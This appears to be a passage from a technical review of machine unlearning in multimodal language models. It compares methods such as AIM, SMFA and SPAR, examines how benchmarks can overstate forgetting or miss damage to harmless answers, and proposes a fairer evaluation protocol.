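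### Is the encoder a sensible place to make the change?

*Where Identity Lives* (Ko et al.) found that identity and ordinary vision share weights most heavily in the encoder and projector, and concluded that the backbone's MLPs were the safer place to edit. AIM, by the same five authors, changes only the encoder, which appears to go against that conclusion.

The two findings can both be true because the overlap test ignores the signs of the gradients. If the identity gradient is (1, 1) and the vision gradient is (1, −1), the overlap is at its maximum, but a step along (1, 1) changes identity answers and, to first order, doesn't change visual answers.

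But AIM's Fisher division can't produce such a step, because it also uses one squared value per weight. If identity and vision depend on the same weights in the same proportions, it slows changes to both equally. Its Fisher values also come from retained portraits, so they don't directly protect perception in the forgotten ones. The good perception scores are therefore probably due more to the small size of the change and to the target, which Lee and colleagues chose because it changed identity answers much more than perception answers.

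The hidden-state analysis does not show that the encoder stores identities, because Lee and colleagues found the same clusters in models where fine-tuning had changed only the backbone.

A rough comparison on ReMem suggests that unlearning in the encoder harms answers about retained people. PAVA lowered exact answers about one person to 37 per cent and left 96 per cent of answers about retained people correct. AIM, from almost the same starting score, reached 30.0 per cent but left only 76.7 per cent correct. The papers may have used different questions, and AIM forgot slightly more, but that 7-point difference in forgetting does not easily explain a 23-point loss for retained people.

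AIM preserved answers about visible attributes fairly well, although the overlap test would predict a loss there. However, the model became worse at telling the remaining people apart. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it mistook a retained woman, Amira Hassan, for someone called Isabella Rodriguez. AUVIC had a similar problem with public figures who look alike. An encoder can apparently still capture the visible details of a face while confusing whose it is, so a developer who changes the encoder needs to test recognition of other people as well as ordinary vision.

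## What do the standard forgetting scores fail to show?

Most unlearning papers judge a method by how often the model still answers questions about the people it should forget and about those it should remember. Both scores can look good even when the model has lost other abilities. A low forget score can also be misleading, because the model may still recognise the person, or may never have learned the facts properly.

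### What the model still sees in the picture

A model that has unlearned a woman's identity should still be able to detect whether she is wearing earrings. AIM's perception test measures this ability, and Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, designed S-MLLMUn Bench to test it. The benchmark has 1,000 invented people, each with a computer-generated face, a written profile, and a medical image of an eye with a clinical description. Some questions test facts about the person, asked with the picture or in text alone. Others test image understanding, through visible details of the face and descriptions of the eye images.

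The unlearning method receives only as many examples to retain as examples to forget, and the test questions use new wording. Another model, Qwen-Plus, scores each answer's correctness from 0 to 10. The table gives these scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it had to forget 5 per cent of the people. Each cell gives three scores, in order, for image understanding, facts asked with a picture, and facts asked in text.

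| Model | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 7.81 / 1.26 / 0.60 | 7.90 / 1.21 / 0.59 |
| Starting model | 7.82 / 6.38 / 8.65 | 7.77 / 6.89 / 8.88 |
| Gradient difference | 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.49 |
| KL minimisation | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.05 |
| MANU | 6.84 / 4.47 / 6.52 | 7.01 / 4.29 / 6.82 |
| Training to refuse | 6.91 / 4.98 / 6.10 | 7.29 / 5.44 / 8.55 |
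| Zeng and colleagues' method | 7.21 / 4.97 / 5.74 | 7.32 / 5.97 / 8.58 |

Gradient difference and KL minimisation had by far the best forget scores, lower even than those of the model that had never learned the profiles, because their answers had turned into repeated fragments. MANU's answers were more readable, but its forgetting was hardly selective, and it scored slightly lower on picture questions about retained people than on those about forgotten people.

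MANU and refusal training each lowered image understanding for the forgotten people by about 12 per cent. The damage was greater in LLaVA-OneVision-7B when 15 per cent of the people were to be forgotten, where refusal training lowered the score from 7.64 to 5.34.

Performance fell mostly on the eye images, while scores on faces stayed fairly stable. When asked to describe one eye image, the model trained to refuse responded that it didn't have the answer. This loss is harder to interpret than a failure to detect earrings, because the eye images also appear in the fine-tuning and unlearning data, and each clinical description is part of a person's profile. A diagnosis is the kind of private fact that a person might ask a developer to delete.

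Word overlap would have been a poor measure of image understanding here. It rose from 0.39 to 0.71 when Qwen learned the profiles, though the correctness score didn't change. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model the expected phrasing, so a later fall in overlap could simply mean that the phrasing had changed.

Zeng and colleagues put LoRA matrices in all the linear layers for the training-based methods, and MANU prunes neurons in both the encoder and the backbone. They don't report results for each component separately, so their benchmark measures the damage but can't show which component caused it.

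### How the retaining anchor works

The paper's own method, the Sculpted Memory Forgetting Adapter (SMFA), starts with two separate rounds of training. The first trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people, with some ordinary training on retained people, and changes each weight by an amount f. The second trains a fresh copy on only the few retained examples and changes each weight by an amount a. The changes from the second round form the *retaining anchor*, which shows the direction each weight moves during training on what the model should keep.

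SMFA then cancels the forgetting change in a weight if two conditions hold:

f × a < 0, and |f| > kρ|a|

The first condition means that the two changes have opposite signs. In the second, ρ is the overall size of the forgetting update divided by that of the anchor, and Zeng and colleagues set k to 5. If ρ = 2, the forgetting change must be more than ten times as large as the anchor's.

| Forgetting change f | Anchor change a | Limit, 10 × \|a\| | Result |
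|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.2 | cancelled |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | kept, same direction |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 1.0 | kept, below the limit |

Unlike the squared gradients in MMUnlearner and AIM, the anchor records direction, so the mask can keep a change that helps both goals. The last row shows a weakness in this method, because the mask keeps a change that the anchor opposes five times as strongly as in the first row. This happens because a larger anchor value also raises the limit.

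The ablations show that the mask protects image understanding but weakens forgetting. In LLaVA-OneVision, with 10 per cent of the people to forget, the unmasked update reduced word overlap from 0.71 to 0.20 on picture questions about their facts, and from 0.70 to 0.47 on image understanding for the same people. With the mask, overlap was 0.62 on image understanding but 0.49 on the facts. Cancelling every change that conflicted with the anchor, whatever its size, left overlap on the facts at 0.67, so the model had forgotten almost nothing.

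Part of SMFA's advantage may therefore come from forgetting less. Learning the profiles had added 5.12 points to Qwen's score on factual questions asked with a picture of the people to be forgotten, and SMFA removed only 1.41 of those points. Comparing methods at equal forgetting would show whether the mask protects image understanding better than stopping the unlearning earlier.

### Damage to harmless questions

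General tests of visual ability can also miss damage to harmless answers that resemble the forgotten material. Suppose a developer trains a model not to give instructions for a crime, which it used to write as numbered lists of steps. The model may then get worse at explaining how to plan a party, because a good answer to that question is also a numbered list of steps. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures of this kind, which it calls *knowledge holes*.

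You et al. made their models forget 6,128 examples from SafeEraser and used an equal number of science questions as the retain set. To build the test, they had GPT-4o extract the structure of the harmful answers, such as a numbered procedure or a phrase like "fill A with B", and write harmless questions that called for the same structure. The questions combined 15 topic areas, including cooking and exam revision, with 10 kinds of task. They checked all 800 questions by hand. GPT-4o then judged how often the model refused and rated the quality of its answers from 1 to 10.

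The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-Vet tests combinations of visual skills, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. SPAR is the repair that You and colleagues propose.

| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | MM-Vet | VizWiz | Harmless questions refused (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.0 | 23.8 | 39.6 | 1.3 | 7.17 |
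| KL minimisation | 60.3 | 24.2 | 42.7 | 0.8 | 2.85 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Training to refuse | 5.4 | 23.4 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 3.96 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.0 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 2.9 | 1.47 |
| SPAR | 0.0 | 25.4 | 37.9 | 2.2 | 7.07 |

Representation misdirection is the clearest case. It stopped all the unsafe answers and slightly raised the MM-Vet score, but the model's answers to harmless questions became almost useless. The model rarely refused these questions, so counting refusals would have missed most of the damage.

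The table only partly supports the claim by You et al. that all the methods they tested forgot successfully, scored well on standard tests and still failed on harmless questions. KL minimisation removed few unsafe answers, and NPO scored zero on MM-Vet and VizWiz, so a developer would have noticed the collapse. VizWiz also showed some of the damage from the other methods, with scores falling by 26 per cent after refusal training and 20 per cent after representation misdirection.

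All these runs placed LoRA matrices only in the language backbone, so the encoder and projector stayed unchanged and the damage came from changes to the backbone. The study doesn't show whether training the visual side would cause similar damage. Its questions also mainly concern the structure of text answers. You et al. suggest that forgetting pictures of weapons could weaken recognition of tools or sports equipment, but they leave testing this to later work.

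### Filtering what the forgetting loss can reach

SPAR (Selective Protection with Anchored Regularization) tries to keep general patterns of writing out of the forgetting loss. It runs each harmful answer through a frozen copy of the model that has had further training on the retain set. The directions that account for most of the variation across the tokens' vectors should reflect general structure, You and colleagues argue, while the harmful content should lie in weaker directions. For each token's vector h in the model being trained, SPAR computes

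h′ = h − Σᵣ wᵣ (h · vᵣ) vᵣ

where vᵣ is one of the top two directions from the frozen copy and wᵣ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the token follows that direction compared with the other tokens in the answer. If h = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) and w = 1, then h′ = (0, 1). The forgetting loss acts on h′, so it puts no pressure on the first coordinate.

A second loss trains the model on the general patterns. SPAR blanks out the picture and masks names, numbers and most other content words, then trains the model to predict the words that remain. A third loss keeps the vectors for retained examples close to those of the frozen copy.

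The directions need to come from the frozen copy. When You and colleagues took them from the model being trained, the model still gave unsafe answers to 70.8 per cent of the harmful requests. They think it learned to move the harmful content into the directions that the filter protects. The results are also sensitive to the weight on the retain term. With a third of the chosen weight, answer quality fell to 3.24, and with three times that weight, unsafe answers rose to 66.7 per cent.

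SPAR repaired the holes in one of the two models but failed in the other, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Harmless answers kept their quality, but unsafe answers rose from 17.0 per cent before unlearning to 80.3 per cent after. Without the filter, the rate after unlearning was 18.7 per cent. You et al. think that this model's shorter vectors, with 2,048 numbers instead of 4,096, make structure and content harder to separate, and that the filter protected the wrong patterns.

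### Forgetting the name without forgetting the face

Besides missing damage, the scores can miss knowledge that remains. PULSE found that models often recalled more of the facts they should have forgotten when asked in text than when shown a picture. Even with a picture, the form of the question matters. Lin and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B could identify three celebrities it should have forgotten and seven it should have kept, using the original question, a paraphrase, and a yes-or-no question that supplied the name.

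After UNDIAL, a method that trains the whole model to give the target words less probability, Qwen failed to name the celebrities it was meant to forget in 99.7 per cent of cases. When the question supplied the correct name, it still answered yes 64 per cent of the time. Much of the recognition probably survived, but the test pairs each picture only with the right name, so a model that answered yes to every name would also seem to recognise everyone. Asking about the same pictures with wrong names would help show whether Qwen recognises the celebrities or just tends to answer yes.

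Lin and colleagues group the methods by the part of the model they change. The average below combines forgetting and retention over the three forms of question, and general ability is the average score on four standard visual tests.

| Part changed | Methods tested | Average | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | – | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| All parameters | 8 | 43.9 to 72.5 | 46.6 to 59.4 |
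| Vision encoder | 3 | 61.7 to 98.9 | 58.8 to 60.5 |
| Selected parameters | 2 | 57.8 to 89.4 | 26.3 to 60.7 |

Opposite failures can both produce an average near 50. The model scores 50.5 before unlearning because it recognises almost everyone, and 50.0 after gradient ascent because it recognises almost no one. The encoder group has the highest scores, but its best method, HFRU, comes from the same team. Scores also vary widely within the group, so the forgetting loss matters at least as much as the choice of the encoder.

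Lin and colleagues then tested whether forgotten names could be recovered, and no group of methods resisted recovery as a whole. Among methods that change all the parameters, several kept the forgotten names hidden in the mildest test only because the model could no longer name the retained people either. Others preserved more of the model, but forgotten names could be recovered from it. In the encoder group, HFRU passed the mildest test but not the stronger ones, and RAZOR weakened even in the mildest. MMUnlearner did well when the question asked for a name, but SLUG, which also changes selected parameters, did badly. These results come from one small model and ten celebrities, so they can't establish a general ranking of components.

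### Did the model know the facts to begin with?

In the paper on ReMem, Kwon and colleagues object that a model's failure to give a woman's address after unlearning proves very little if the model never properly learned the address. They fine-tuned models on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench and found that exact-match scores for details such as names and jobs were very low before any unlearning.

When completing a sentence that names the person in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high probability to the names of 20 public figures it could already recognize, but low probability to the names of the invented people in FIUBench. Causal tracing also found layers that clearly restored a public figure's name, but only weak and scattered effects for an invented person.

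Two features of the older benchmarks seem to be responsible. They include too few training examples about each person. When Kwon and colleagues increased the number from 20 to 200, exact matches rose, though signs of overfitting appeared at 180. The older benchmarks also rarely name the person in a picture question, so the model has to learn the face and the fact together. In their tests, the model learned best when 70 per cent of the questions included the name.

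On MLLMU-Bench, different groups report starting accuracies of about 40 to 46 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on multiple-choice picture questions, though some report more. If there are four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, then

share of answers known = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 45.8 per cent means the model could answer about 28 per cent of the questions without guessing, or 35 questions in a forget set of 125. An accuracy of 39.2 per cent means it could answer about 19 per cent, or 24 questions. The starting model therefore scores at most 21 percentage points above guessing, and the gap may be smaller, since a model can sometimes guess a birthplace or a job from a portrait.

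Sampling error could account for much of that distance. With 125 questions and an accuracy near 30 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 8 points either way. The differences of one to four points that separate many methods and components on this benchmark therefore mean little unless repeated runs or a question-by-question comparison shows they are consistent.

The retain scores have the same problem. When Huo and colleagues trained LLaVA's backbone and projector, accuracy on pictures of retained people fell from 45.2 to 43.2 per cent. This two-point drop understates the loss, which was about a tenth of the model's original accuracy above chance.

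The objection applies to some results on MLLMU-Bench more than others. Ko and colleagues reported that 72 per cent of LLaVA's free answers about the people to be forgotten were correct before unlearning, though their grading was lenient. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.0 per cent on multiple choice before unlearning. How well a model learned the facts depends on the model and its training as well as the benchmark, so every paper needs to report it.

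### Measurements for a fair comparison of components

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, identify further problems with current tests. Many benchmarks test models on the same examples used for unlearning. On new examples, models often forget less and retain less, and the gap was larger when unlearning used pictures than when it used text. Most benchmarks also test knowledge that models learned in recent fine-tuning. When Chew and colleagues applied NPO with the same settings to real and invented faces and landmarks, knowledge of the invented ones dropped sharply within one epoch, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

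The third problem is using one learning rate for every method. Representation misdirection clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL minimisation did better at 0.00005.

To compare components fairly, researchers would therefore need to tune the learning rate for each one and stop every run at the same level of forgetting. They would also need a starting model that has been shown to answer questions about the facts correctly when given new portraits and new wording. They would then repeat each run with several random seeds and measure the following each time.

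| What to measure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Facts about forgotten people, asked with new portraits | Familiar portraits can exaggerate forgetting |
| The same facts asked in text alone | Picture questions can miss facts left in the backbone |
| Yes-or-no questions with right and wrong names | The model may withhold a name but still recognise the face |
| Relevance and correctness, scored separately | Broken answers can pass for forgetting |
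| Visible details in the forgotten people's portraits | Retained portraits can miss this damage |
| Recognition of other people, including lookalikes and people absent from the retain set | Training on retained people can hide wider confusion |
| Several standard visual tests, reported one by one | An average can hide a large loss in one ability |
| Harmless questions that resemble the forgotten material | General tests can miss knowledge holes |
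| Recovery of forgotten knowledge, relative to how much the method removed | A method that removed little has little to recover |

PAVA's evaluation included relevance scores and a relearning test, but Ko and colleagues ran each setting only once. The forget set also has to be large enough. About 500 independent questions would cut the margin of error from 8 points to 4.

When the backbone is frozen during unlearning, researchers can check the experiment with questions that have no picture. The answers should be the same before and after unlearning, apart from any randomness in generation. If they change, the cause is probably a placeholder image, a weight that was not actually frozen, or noise in the evaluation, and researchers should find out which before they compare components.

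Real people need a different forgetting target from invented ones, because there is no model trained only on the retain set to compare against. One option is to ask the same questions about people of similar age, nationality and profession who are too obscure for the model to know. The model's scores on these questions would estimate how well it can guess. Unlearning a component could then count as successful if the model's scores for the celebrity fell to about that level.
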